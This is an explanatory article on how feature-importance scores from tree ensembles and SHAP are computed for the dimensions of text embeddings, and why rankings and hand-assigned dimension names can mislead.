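# Interpreting feature-importance scores for the dimensions of neural network embeddings

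## What does it mean to rank the dimensions of an embedding by importance?

A neural network that works with text, images or places usually starts by turning each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network that produces the embedding is the encoder. Similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings, which is why search engines and classifiers often use them instead of raw text or pixels. The numbers come without labels, and ranking them by importance is one way to find out which ones matter for a given property, such as whether a sentence is emotional. An analyst trains a second, simpler model to predict the property from the numbers, scores each number by how much that model depends on it, and often assigns names to the highest-scoring ones.

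### Embeddings, dimensions and directions

*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes how a text encoder turns a text into a single vector. The first layer gives each token (a word or part of one) a vector. Further layers transform these vectors, and a last step, often plain averaging, combines them into one vector that has the same number of dimensions however long the text is. For instance, the sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers for any sentence or paragraph, according to its Hugging Face model card. To compare two texts with embeddings x and y, a program typically computes the dot product, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ, or the cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

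Each coordinate of an embedding e is a dimension, identified only by its index, such as dimension 17. A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ, where the weight wᵢ sets how much coordinate eᵢ counts. Dimension 17 is the direction with a weight of 1 in position 17 and 0 everywhere else. The combination 0.6e₁₇ − 0.8e₄₀ is also a direction, and nothing in the definition makes it less fundamental than dimension 17. Ranking single dimensions therefore covers only n of the infinitely many directions.

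People want explanations of embeddings because so many systems now use them. A user may ask why a search returned one document and left out another. Opitz and colleagues point out that a high similarity score may reflect shared meaning, relevance or merely shared words, and that operators in sensitive domains may have to justify an output in a legal setting. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) still describes ordinary text embeddings as difficult to interpret, and names law and medicine as fields where this is a serious problem.

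People want different things from an explanation. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the developers who build a model, who mostly want to improve its performance, from the decision makers who use its predictions and the people affected by those predictions, who may want to contest them. A scientist may have no interest in the model itself and want to use it to learn something about language or land cover.

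### The procedure

The analyst takes examples that people have already labelled, such as sentences marked as emotional or neutral, and runs them through the encoder. This produces a table with one row per sentence, one column per dimension and a final column for the label. The analyst then uses the table to train the surrogate, the simpler model they will inspect in place of the network.

Tree ensembles are popular surrogates. A decision tree sorts the rows by a series of threshold tests (is dimension 17 above 0.03? if so, is dimension 202 below −0.1?) and assigns a label at the end of each path. A random forest grows many trees, each on a random sample of the rows, and takes their majority vote. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones.

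The analyst then gives every dimension an importance score. Random forests have a built-in score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), which measures how cleanly splits on a dimension separate the labels. Permutation importance is how much accuracy the surrogate loses when the analyst shuffles one dimension's values across the examples. A SHAP value is a dimension's share of a single prediction, and analysts average the absolute values of these shares over many predictions to rank the dimensions. The analyst sorts the dimensions by score and keeps the top ten or twenty. In more ambitious versions, the analyst also names each of these dimensions and shows the result in a bar chart or heatmap.

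Bakowski (2026), in *The power of context*, used most of this procedure to predict the origins of Hindi words. Hindi has many pairs of near-synonyms in which one word comes from Sanskrit and the other from Persian or Arabic. Bakowski chose 135 such pairs and turned each of the 270 words into 200 numbers with word2vec, an older method that derives a word's vector from the words around it. A random forest then learned to predict a word's origin. Its accuracy averaged about 88% over 100,000 random divisions into training and test words, compared with about 50% for guessing. Bakowski ranked the dimensions using SHAP values, but even the top dimension moved predictions only within a range of −0.10 to +0.06. Forests given just the first 50 dimensions got slightly above 80%, and with dimensions picked at random, accuracy levelled off at around the same number. A ranking always puts some dimension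 first, even if it is not much more important than the rest. Bakowski did not name any of the dimensions.

In *LLM-Augmented Symptom Analysis for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction*, Yang, Men and colleagues (2025) wrote twenty synthetic symptom descriptions and embedded them with ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on hospital notes. They then fitted a random forest to the 768 dimensions, using fourteen of the texts (70%) for training. They charted the ten dimensions with the highest MDI and acknowledged that nobody can interpret these dimensions clinically, but still credited the chart with "a great deal of transparency".

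A tutorial on the site Machine Learning Mastery is another example of this habit, with a linear surrogate. It embeds 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive, with a small sentence encoder and trains a logistic regression, which multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds the results. The classifier gets 77% of 200 test reviews right. The tutorial concludes from the SHAP plot that dimension 208 is "the primary signal for negative reviews".

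### Columns with names and columns with numbers

Analysts developed these scores largely for ordinary tables, where they don't have to work out what each column represents. *Census income classification with XGBoost*, a worked example in the SHAP software's documentation, trains boosted trees on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using columns such as age, capital gain and relationship status. The ranking puts relationship status above capital gain overall, while the detailed plot shows that capital gain changes a few predictions by a large amount and age changes all of them by a small amount. Readers can dispute these results immediately because they already know what the columns mean, and those meanings don't depend on the model or the ranking.

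Even features with names can confuse the people who have to use them. Zytek and colleagues, who argue that models are "only as interpretable as their features", showed child welfare screeners explanations of a risk score from a simple linear model with more than 400 hand-made features. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features themselves, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

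With an embedding the difficulty starts earlier, since there is no wording to misread. A name such as "emotionality" enters only after the ranking, when someone looks at a high-scoring dimension and decides what it seems to be about. The name is a hypothesis about the column, and the importance score is no evidence for it beyond showing that the column helped to predict a label. (It is possible to build embeddings the other way round. In the kind that Oda and colleagues work on, each dimension is the answer to a fixed yes/no question such as "Is it about health?", so the meaning comes first.)

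### Semantic Axis Decomposition

*Semantic Axis Decomposition of Transformer Embeddings* (Schetnikov, 2025), a short note from May 2025 by an independent researcher, centres on the naming step and applies the procedure in nearly its simplest form. Schetnikov's forum announcement lists three steps: use a random forest to find the most important dimensions for various semantic labels, assign meanings to the top ones by hand (for example, "dim_17 = emotionality"), and draw a heatmap of how sentences score on the named dimensions. Other names include "scientificness" and "question intent". Schetnikov hoped this would be a practical path towards explaining embeddings.

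Schetnikov presented the version of 25 May 2025 as "a conceptual and visual demonstration", without code. The note is unobjectionable as a demonstration of what a readable picture of an embedding might look like if the names were right. The version of 27 May keeps that description but also proposes stacking extra layers, or "capsules", on each dimension, cites an accuracy gain of 4.45% from navigating them, and adds an experiment with enough detail to check.

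The experiment used 150 phrases in four classes (emotional, scientific, neutral, question), the 384-dimensional encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and a logistic regression trained on 70% of the phrases, leaving 45 for testing. Schetnikov set dimensions to zero one at a time and found that 383, all but one, were "neutral", meaning that their removal changed accuracy by less than 0.001. With 45 test phrases, accuracy can only change in steps of 1/45, or about 0.022, so removing any one of these 383 dimensions did not change the number of correct answers.

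This result suggests that the classifier could do without almost any single dimension, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that assigns one dimension each to emotionality, scientificness and question intent. If the classifier had depended heavily on three particular dimensions, removing any of them should have hurt its performance. The dimensions may still be related to the labels, because other dimensions may carry the same information, and 45 phrases are too few to reveal a small effect.

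Schetnikov then added a constant to each neutral dimension in turn across the test phrases. Accuracy rose for 87 of the 383 dimensions, at best from 93.33% to 95.56%. That is an increase from 42 correct phrases to 43, so every gain was a single phrase. A logistic regression scores class k as bₖ + Σᵢ wₖᵢxᵢ. Adding a constant α to dimension j of every phrase adds wₖⱼα to that score for every phrase, which has the same effect as changing the intercept bₖ. The shifts moved the boundaries between classes, and some moved them enough to correct one of the three phrases the classifier had been getting wrong. One-phrase gains from what amounts to a changed intercept cannot support Schetnikov's conclusion that many "dead" dimensions are "semantically reactivatable".

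Neither test checks whether the dimensions' names are accurate. To check "emotionality", someone would have to collect new sentences, have people rate how emotional they are, and see whether the values of dimension 17 correlate with the ratings.

### Three claims in one sentence

The tutorial concludes that dimension 208 is the primary signal for negative film reviews. This could mean that values of dimension 208 differ between negative and positive reviews in this collection, that the logistic regression relies on the dimension, or that the network that produced the embedding, or a system built on the embedding, relies on it. The first claim is about a dataset, the second about a surrogate and the third about a network, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

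Suppose that dimensions 17 and 40 of an encoder always have equal values, high for emotional sentences and low for the rest, so both are associated with the label. If a decision tree happens to split on dimension 17, splitting on dimension 40 as well adds no information, so only 17 gets a score. But a content filter built on the same embedding might use dimension 40 and ignore 17. The tree's ranking would then put a dimension the filter ignores above the one it uses, even though the scores were calculated correctly.

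Measuring association does not require a surrogate. An analyst can compare the dimension's values between the label groups, preferably on examples not used to choose the dimension, and must account for the number of dimensions tested. With 384 dimensions and the usual 5% threshold, about 19 would pass even if none were related to the label. Very small samples make this worse. If the fourteen training texts of Yang and colleagues were seven high-risk and seven low-risk, a dimension of pure noise would have a 1 in 1,716 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 768 independent noise dimensions, the chance of at least one perfect separator would be better than one in three.

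To test the claim about the surrogate, the analyst has to perturb the dimension and measure how the surrogate's accuracy changes, ideally on held-out data. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, states that the resulting score reflects how important a feature is "for a particular model", not its intrinsic predictive value. The page adds that a feature with low importance for a bad model may be very important for a good one, so the analyst has to check the surrogate's accuracy first. It also notes that when two features are correlated, shuffling one leaves the model with access to the other, so both can look unimportant.

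Some scores combine the two kinds of evidence. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) defines an Embedding Dimension Importance score for each linguistic property as a weighted sum. The most heavily weighted term comes from Wilcoxon's test, a significance test for differences between paired values. Another term is the size of the dimension's coefficient in a logistic regression, set to zero unless the dimension is among the last 20 left after repeated elimination of the least useful ones. A dimension that the regression discarded can therefore still score well because its values differ between the paired sentences, and the total score alone does not distinguish it from a dimension that the regression kept.

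The same choice arises within SHAP. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of computing Shapley values that treat correlated features differently. One credits only the features the model uses, while the other also credits features that carry the same information. The researchers argue that neither is right in general. In their credit risk example, the aim is to explain what the lending model does, while in their biological discovery example, it is to learn about the data through the model. Bakowski's question, whether context reveals a Hindi word's origin, is of the second kind, so it hardly matters which dimensions the forest used.

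The claim about the network needs the most evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that one can decode from a network's internal state and information that the network's later computations use. They recommend removing or changing the information to see whether those computations change as expected. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the vectors at the objects' positions flipped the model's answer, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

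Sentence embeddings add a further complication because the embedding is the encoder's final output, so no later part of the encoder uses it. "The network uses dimension 208" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what takes the embedding as input, such as a classification layer or a search engine that ranks documents by dot product. Every dimension contributes a term xᵢyᵢ to the dot product, so the search engine uses all of them, and the remaining question is how much each one changes the order of the results.

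### Predicting the label or copying the network

The word "surrogate" refers to two kinds of model, which differ in what they learn to predict. In the examples so far, the surrogate predicted a label from outside the network (a word's etymology, a reviewer's verdict or a risk level). The other kind predicts the network's own output. For example, OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a method that trains a decision tree to minimize the gap between its predictions and the original model's.

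A copying surrogate has a natural test of quality. If fᵢ is the network's output for example i, f̄ the average of those outputs and gᵢ the surrogate's prediction, then

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(gᵢ − fᵢ)² / Σᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Near 1, the copy is close on these examples; near 0, it does no better than always predicting the average. The true labels appear nowhere in the formula. Where the network mistakes a sarcastic review for a favourable one, a good copy makes the same mistake, whereas a surrogate trained on human labels learns to give the right answer. The importance scores of a label-trained surrogate may therefore go to dimensions that would have corrected the network's error, had the network relied on them.

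Many embedding models don't produce an answer that a surrogate could copy. Word2vec doesn't output a word's etymology, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 returns 384 numbers, none of which is an emotionality rating. Interpretability researchers call a surrogate trained on labels for such properties a probe, and its accuracy shows that the information is in the embedding. Copying becomes possible once a downstream model, such as a classifier trained together with the encoder, produces an answer. Even a copy with R² close to 1 may get the same answers from different dimensions, as the tree that uses dimension 17 would if it learned to imitate the filter that uses dimension 40.

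## How do tree ensembles compute importance, and where do the scores mislead?

Analysts mostly use four importance scores with random forests and boosted trees: MDI, gain, permutation importance and SHAP values. MDI and gain are calculated from records of training, whereas permutation importance and SHAP values are calculated by running the trained model on altered or incomplete inputs. The four scores measure different things, so they can rank the same model's dimensions differently.

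### How trees divide the data

The training algorithm builds a decision tree from the top down. It tries every threshold on every available dimension and keeps the split that best separates the labels, without checking whether another would allow better splits later. It then does the same within each of the two resulting groups. Because each split uses only one dimension, a tree has to approximate a diagonal boundary such as e₁₇ + e₄₀ = 0 with a staircase of small splits on both dimensions. Both dimensions then receive importance, although the label depends on a single direction.

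*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) describes two ways a random forest makes its trees differ. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the original examples, and each split chooses from a small random subset of the dimensions. A common subset size is the square root of the total, or about 20 for a 384-dimensional embedding. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples. The remaining 37% are "out of bag" for that tree and can serve as its test set.

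A boosted ensemble adds up its trees' outputs instead of taking a vote. *XGBoost* (2016) introduced a widely used boosting library whose training algorithm chooses each new tree to reduce the loss (the training error).

### Mean decrease in impurity

MDI starts from a measure of how mixed a group of examples is. With two labels, one of which makes up a share p of the group, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 for a pure group. If a node t holds n of the N training examples and sends n_L of them left and n_R right, the split earns

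(n/N) × [G(t) − (n_L/n) G(left) − (n_R/n) G(right)],

where G is the impurity. The MDI of a dimension is the sum of these amounts over all the splits that use it, averaged over the trees.

Suppose a tree receives 100 sentences, 50 emotional and 50 neutral. It splits on dimension 17, which puts 40 emotional and 10 neutral sentences on one side and the reverse on the other. The impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32 on both sides, so dimension 17 scores 0.18. The tree then splits the mostly emotional group on dimension 202, into 40 sentences (38 emotional) and 10 sentences (2 emotional). The impurity in that group falls from 0.32 to a weighted average of 0.14, also a drop of 0.18, but the group holds only half of the sentences, so dimension 202 scores 0.09. For the same drop in impurity, a dimension therefore scores higher when the tree uses it near the top, where splits cover more sentences.

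Strobl and colleagues tested MDI on simulated data with 120 cases and five inputs. One input was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In the first simulation no input was related to the label, so all five should have scored the same. Over 1,000 runs, MDI strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. In the second simulation only the two-category input mattered, and MDI failed to identify it even though it moved the probability of a positive label from 30% to 70%.

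Inputs that offer more ways to split the data have more chances to score well by luck. An input with two categories offers one split, an unordered input with four categories offers seven, and a continuous input with 120 distinct values offers 119. The best of 119 chance results usually beats a single chance result. Strobl and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling makes this worse, because examples that appear two or three times in a sample exaggerate accidental associations.

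Within one embedding, this bias mostly cancels out. The dimensions are all continuous and have roughly as many distinct values as there are examples, so they all offer about the same number of cutpoints. The bias returns if the analyst adds a column such as a patient's sex, which has only one cutpoint, while each dimension has hundreds.

The number of dimensions is a bigger problem. With a dataset as small as Yang and colleagues' fourteen texts, some of the 768 dimensions are likely to separate the labels well by chance. MDI cannot discount them because it measures the fall in impurity on the same examples the tree used to choose the split.

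Several methods try to correct these problems. Strobl and colleagues recommend trees that choose each input with a significance test before looking for a threshold, trained on subsamples drawn without replacement. With inputs ranked by permutation importance instead of MDI, these forests put the informative input first in 99.4% of runs when its effect was strongest, compared with 92.8% for standard forests. When its effect was weakest, the figures were 37.0% and 19.4%, and guessing among the five inputs would give 20%. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, correct the impurity score itself and report that the corrected version is almost as fast to compute as the original. *ShadowVIMP* accounts for the number of inputs by selecting them with permutation-based tests that control for multiple testing.

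### Gain in boosted trees

Gain is the equivalent of MDI for boosted trees. For each example i, the algorithm computes gᵢ, the slope of the loss at the current prediction, and hᵢ, its curvature. If G and H are the sums of these over a group, a split into left and right groups earns

½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ,

where λ and γ are penalties that discourage complicated trees. A dimension's gain is the total over the splits that use it.

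Suppose people rated four sentences 3, 4, 6 and 7 for emotionality, and the model currently predicts 5 for all of them. If the loss is half the squared error, g is the prediction minus the rating (2, 1, −1 and −2) and every h is 1. A split between the second and third sentences gives G_L = 3, G_R = −3 and H_L = H_R = 2. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is ½ × (9/3 + 9/3 − 0) = 3.

Tree ensembles also compute gain on the training data. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) proves that, without the penalties, the gain of a split on this data is never negative. It is zero only if both sides would get the same correction, which is rare. A dimension of pure noise therefore gains a little importance nearly every time a tree splits on it, and no negative gains offset these amounts.

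Tree importance scores have another flaw, which would remain even with unlimited data. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small models that predict a risk score from fever and cough, with equal numbers of patients in each of the four combinations. Model A gives 80 if a patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 to this score whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more in B. A's tree splits on fever first, and B's splits on cough first.

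If gain is measured as the reduction in variance, cough scores 800 and fever 400 in model A, while cough scores 625 and fever 800 in model B. Cough has a larger effect in model B than in model A, and a larger effect than fever, yet its score falls and it ranks below fever. This happens because gain depends on the order of the splits. When two inputs work in combination, the first split reduces the variance little, and most of the gain goes to the second. Permutation importance and averaged SHAP values both rank cough first in model B.

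### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores the tree's structure and looks only at its predictions:

importance of j = accuracy on the original examples − accuracy after shuffling dimension j.

Suppose the tree from the MDI example had stopped after splitting on dimension 17, and 100 new sentences fall into the two groups in the same proportions. The tree labels 80 of them correctly. Shuffling the values of dimension 17 across the sentences makes the tree's predictions unrelated to the labels, so it gets 50 right on average, and the dimension's importance is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results. In a forest, each tree can be tested on its out-of-bag examples, which it wasn't trained on, so that dimensions don't score highly because of chance patterns in the training data.

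Permutation importance can mislead when dimensions are correlated. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling one column creates combinations of values that never occur. In a table with columns for sex and pregnancy, shuffling would test the model on "pregnant men as often as pregnant women". The training data contains no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

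In one simulation, ten inputs had known effects on the outcome. Five had equal effects, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and small neural networks ranked the two correlated inputs above the other three, and often above an input whose effect was 20% larger. Linear regression, which extrapolates correctly when the true relationship is linear, ranked the inputs correctly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, all three methods agreed.

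In a simpler simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is highly correlated with it, so the training points lie along a diagonal. A forest fits the data well near the diagonal. In the empty corners, where x₁ is high and x₂ low or the reverse, some trees base their predictions on x₁ and others on x₂. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, where the predictions change, so x₂ appears important even though it has no effect on the outcome.

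Embeddings have the same problem. Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and replacing one coordinate with a value from another sentence's embedding generally changes that length and breaks any correlations with other dimensions. The surrogate then classifies a vector that the encoder could not have produced. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2026) still lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions that standard explanation methods handle poorly.

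One repair is to shuffle a dimension only among examples that are similar in the other dimensions. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) uses each tree's learned thresholds on the inputs correlated with the input of interest to divide the data into cells, then shuffles the input of interest within each cell. In the paper's simulation, correlated and uncorrelated inputs with equally strong effects received almost equal scores. Correlated inputs with weak or no effects still scored too high, but by much less than with ordinary shuffling. On a real dataset of 310 short protein fragments with 104 chemical properties, the method moved one polarity measure from eleventh place to seventh.

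Another fix is to retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch remove or shuffle a column, train a new model and compare its error with the original's, so that neither model has to extrapolate. In their analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining. The dataset also records the "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained model can use instead. Retraining measures whether a dimension is replaceable, but not whether the original surrogate relies on it.

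Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found no bias towards correlated inputs when none of the inputs was related to the outcome. When some were, correlated inputs scored higher, but the researchers argue that whether this counts as bias depends on the application. In genetics, a cluster of correlated markers with high scores can help to locate the region of the genome that contains the variant that matters. High scores shared by a group of correlated inputs are less help to someone who wants to know what dimension 17 in particular represents.

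Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) agree with the critics in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They propose new conditional scores and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One of the scores uses "knockoffs", which are artificial columns that copy the correlations of the real ones but carry no extra information about the label. Conditional methods need a good model of how each dimension depends on the rest, and such a model is hard to estimate for 384 dimensions from a few hundred sentences.

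### Two dimensions with the same information

Suppose dimension 40 of an embedding is almost a copy of dimension 17. Without dimension 40, dimension 17 would have an MDI of 0.18, while dimension 202 has 0.12. If every tree can use all dimensions, whichever of 17 and 40 fits a tree's sample slightly better gets nearly all of the 0.18 in that tree. If each is the better fit in half of the trees, both end up with 0.09, and dimension 202 ranks first even though the information in 17 and 40 is more useful for prediction. *Beyond Importance Scores* (Ghorbani, Berenbaum et al., 2021) describes the same winner-takes-all effect in salary prediction, where a tree always splits on a person's degree instead of their years at college if the degree predicts slightly better.

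The outcome changes when each split considers only a random subset of the dimensions. With 20 of 384 dimensions considered per split, both 17 and 40 are available at only about one split in 390, so a tree rarely chooses between them. At least one of them is available almost twice as often as a dimension without a copy would be, so their combined importance may be too high. Strobl and colleagues found in 2008 that forests favour correlated inputs most when the subsets are small. Whether a copy raises or lowers a dimension's rank can therefore depend on the subset size set in the software.

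Permutation importance has a similar problem, and a linear model gives the simplest example. Hooker and Mentch show that, with squared-error loss, shuffling an input with coefficient β and variance V increases the average loss by 2β²V. A model that uses only dimension 17, with a coefficient of 1, gives it an importance of 2V. A model that uses dimensions 17 and 40 equally has a coefficient of ½ for each, so each gets an importance of ½V. The two scores add up to V, half of what dimension 17 got alone, although the predictions are the same. With retraining or conditional shuffling, both dimensions score close to zero because each can replace the other.

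One remedy is to shuffle the two dimensions together, so each sentence's pair of values stays intact. The loss then rises by 2V for both models. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated inputs jointly and then retraining, and show that the joint importance cannot be calculated from the individual scores. An embedding with 384 dimensions has 73,536 pairs, so an analyst would first cluster the dimensions by correlation and then score the clusters.

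Clustering may still miss redundancy that involves many dimensions at once. One dimension can be predictable from fifty others even if its correlation with each of them is small. Such redundancy may be why removing almost any single dimension made no difference in Schetnikov's experiment.

### SHAP values and TreeSHAP

SHAP values divide one prediction among the inputs. The method treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time and measures how much the expected output changes when each one joins. The size of the change depends on who joined earlier, so the method averages over all possible orders. With M inputs, the share of input i is

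φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of inputs that don't include i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are available. The shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

In Lundberg and colleagues' model B, a patient with both fever and cough gets a score of 90, while the average score is 25. The expected score is 45 if only the fever is known and 50 if only the cough is known. Cough adds 50 − 25 = 25 if it comes first and 90 − 45 = 45 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 35. Fever adds 20 or 40, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 65, the difference between the patient's score and the average. In model A, each symptom gets 30. When Lundberg and colleagues showed model A to 34 people and asked them to divide the credit, the most common answer was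 an equal split.

The formula requires v(S) for every set of inputs, and 384 dimensions form 2³⁸⁴ sets. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, avoids computing each one separately by using the structure of the tree. To compute v(S), it starts at the top and follows the usual branch when a test uses a known dimension. If the dimension is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It tracks all the sets at once, so its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth rather than exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain.

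Rankings order features by their average absolute SHAP value over many examples, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) warns that this average combines how often a feature matters with how much it matters. In its model of mortality risk, some medical measurements had low average importance but were extremely important for a few individuals. An embedding dimension that responds strongly to a rare topic could rank low for the same reason.

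*Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) notes that the weights in TreeSHAP's shortcut implicitly assume that the dimensions a tree splits on are independent of the others. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues construct two trees that compute the same function but get different rankings from this version of TreeSHAP. The scores from a later version, interventional TreeSHAP, depend only on the function, but it needs a background sample to average over, and a small sample makes the scores noisy.

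### An unused copy of a used dimension

The two versions of TreeSHAP reflect a disagreement about what it means for a feature to be "unknown". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates this with a model that computes f = x₁ and ignores its second input, x₂. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the model's output is 1, while its average output is ½. The explanation must divide this difference of ½ between the two inputs.

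Conditional SHAP fills in an unknown input with values consistent with the known ones. If only x₂ = 1 is known, then x₁ must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Learning x₂ first adds ½ to the expected output, and learning it second adds nothing. Its SHAP value is the average, ¼, which is half of the total, and x₁ gets the other half.

Interventional SHAP fills in an unknown input with values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs. If only x₂ = 1 is known, x₁ is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected output remains ½. Learning x₂ doesn't change the expected output, whether it comes before or after x₁, so x₂ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₁ gets the full ½.

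The original TreeSHAP can give either answer, even for two trees that both compute f = x₁. If a tree tests only x₁, x₂ gets no credit. But if x₂ differs from x₁ in a few training examples, a tree in a random forest may test x₂ first because x₁ was not in the random subset, then test x₁ on both branches. TreeSHAP estimates the expected output given x₂ = 1 from the training examples on that branch, nearly all of which have x₁ = 1. The estimate is therefore close to 1, and x₂ gets close to half the credit.

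A second model, f = (x₁ + x₂)/2, gives the same predictions as this one on all real data, as long as x₂ always equals x₁. In the table, V is the variance of x₁ and the loss is squared error.

| Score | Model f = x₁ | Model f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2V for x₁, 0 for x₂ | ½V each |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0 for both | 0 for both |
| Both inputs shuffled together | 2V for the pair | 2V for the pair |
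| Interventional SHAP | all to x₁ | half each |
| Conditional SHAP | half each | half each |

Only ordinary permutation importance and interventional SHAP distinguish the models, because they use input combinations that never occur in the data, such as x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The conditional scores exclude such combinations, so they cannot show which of two identical inputs a model uses.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets those inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland object that this version evaluates the model where there is no data and can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features. The two versions agree only if the inputs are independent.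 *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine them by splitting the score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependence between features.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice on real data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still assigned body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the features in the model. In their loan example, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's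 average, is exactly how much setting the feature to its average lowers the output.

Their more informative example used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model to predict the response. Such a model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. For embeddings, the conditional version is therefore suited to finding dimensions that carry information about emotion, while the interventional version is suited to finding the dimensions the surrogate uses, provided the surrogate behaves sensibly on unusual combinations.

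### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

Even with the right version of SHAP, a single value reveals less about a model than it seems to. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

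The theorem applies when someone uses these scores to decide between two hypotheses about how a model behaves near an example, such as whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. If the class of possible models is rich enough, the rate of correctly detecting one behaviour can't exceed the rate of wrongly reporting it, so the scores are no better than random guessing. The proof shows that, for any behaviour near the example and any score, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs far from the example. Completeness makes this possible because the average prediction depends on those distant outputs.

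The theorem's assumptions fit neural networks. They don't strictly cover the step functions that tree ensembles produce, but SHAP values for tree ensembles have the same weakness. Suppose a dimension has values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a tree returns 0 below −0.1, 1 between −0.1 and 0.1, and 2 above that. For a sentence with the value 0, the output and the average output are both 1, so the SHAP value is 0, although a small change in either direction would change the output. If another tree returns 0 below −0.5 and 1 everywhere else, the same sentence gets a SHAP value of ¼, although small changes have no effect on the output.

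This limits statements about individual sentences more than it limits rankings. In the first tree, nine out of ten sentences have a SHAP value of 1 or −1, so the average absolute value correctly shows that the dimension matters. It doesn't show where the output changes or in which direction, and an analyst would need to know both before calling the dimension "emotionality".

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to increase or decrease a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. Methods based only on the immediate surroundings of an example could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

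*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions if there is one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups, which supports scoring clusters of embedding dimensions together.

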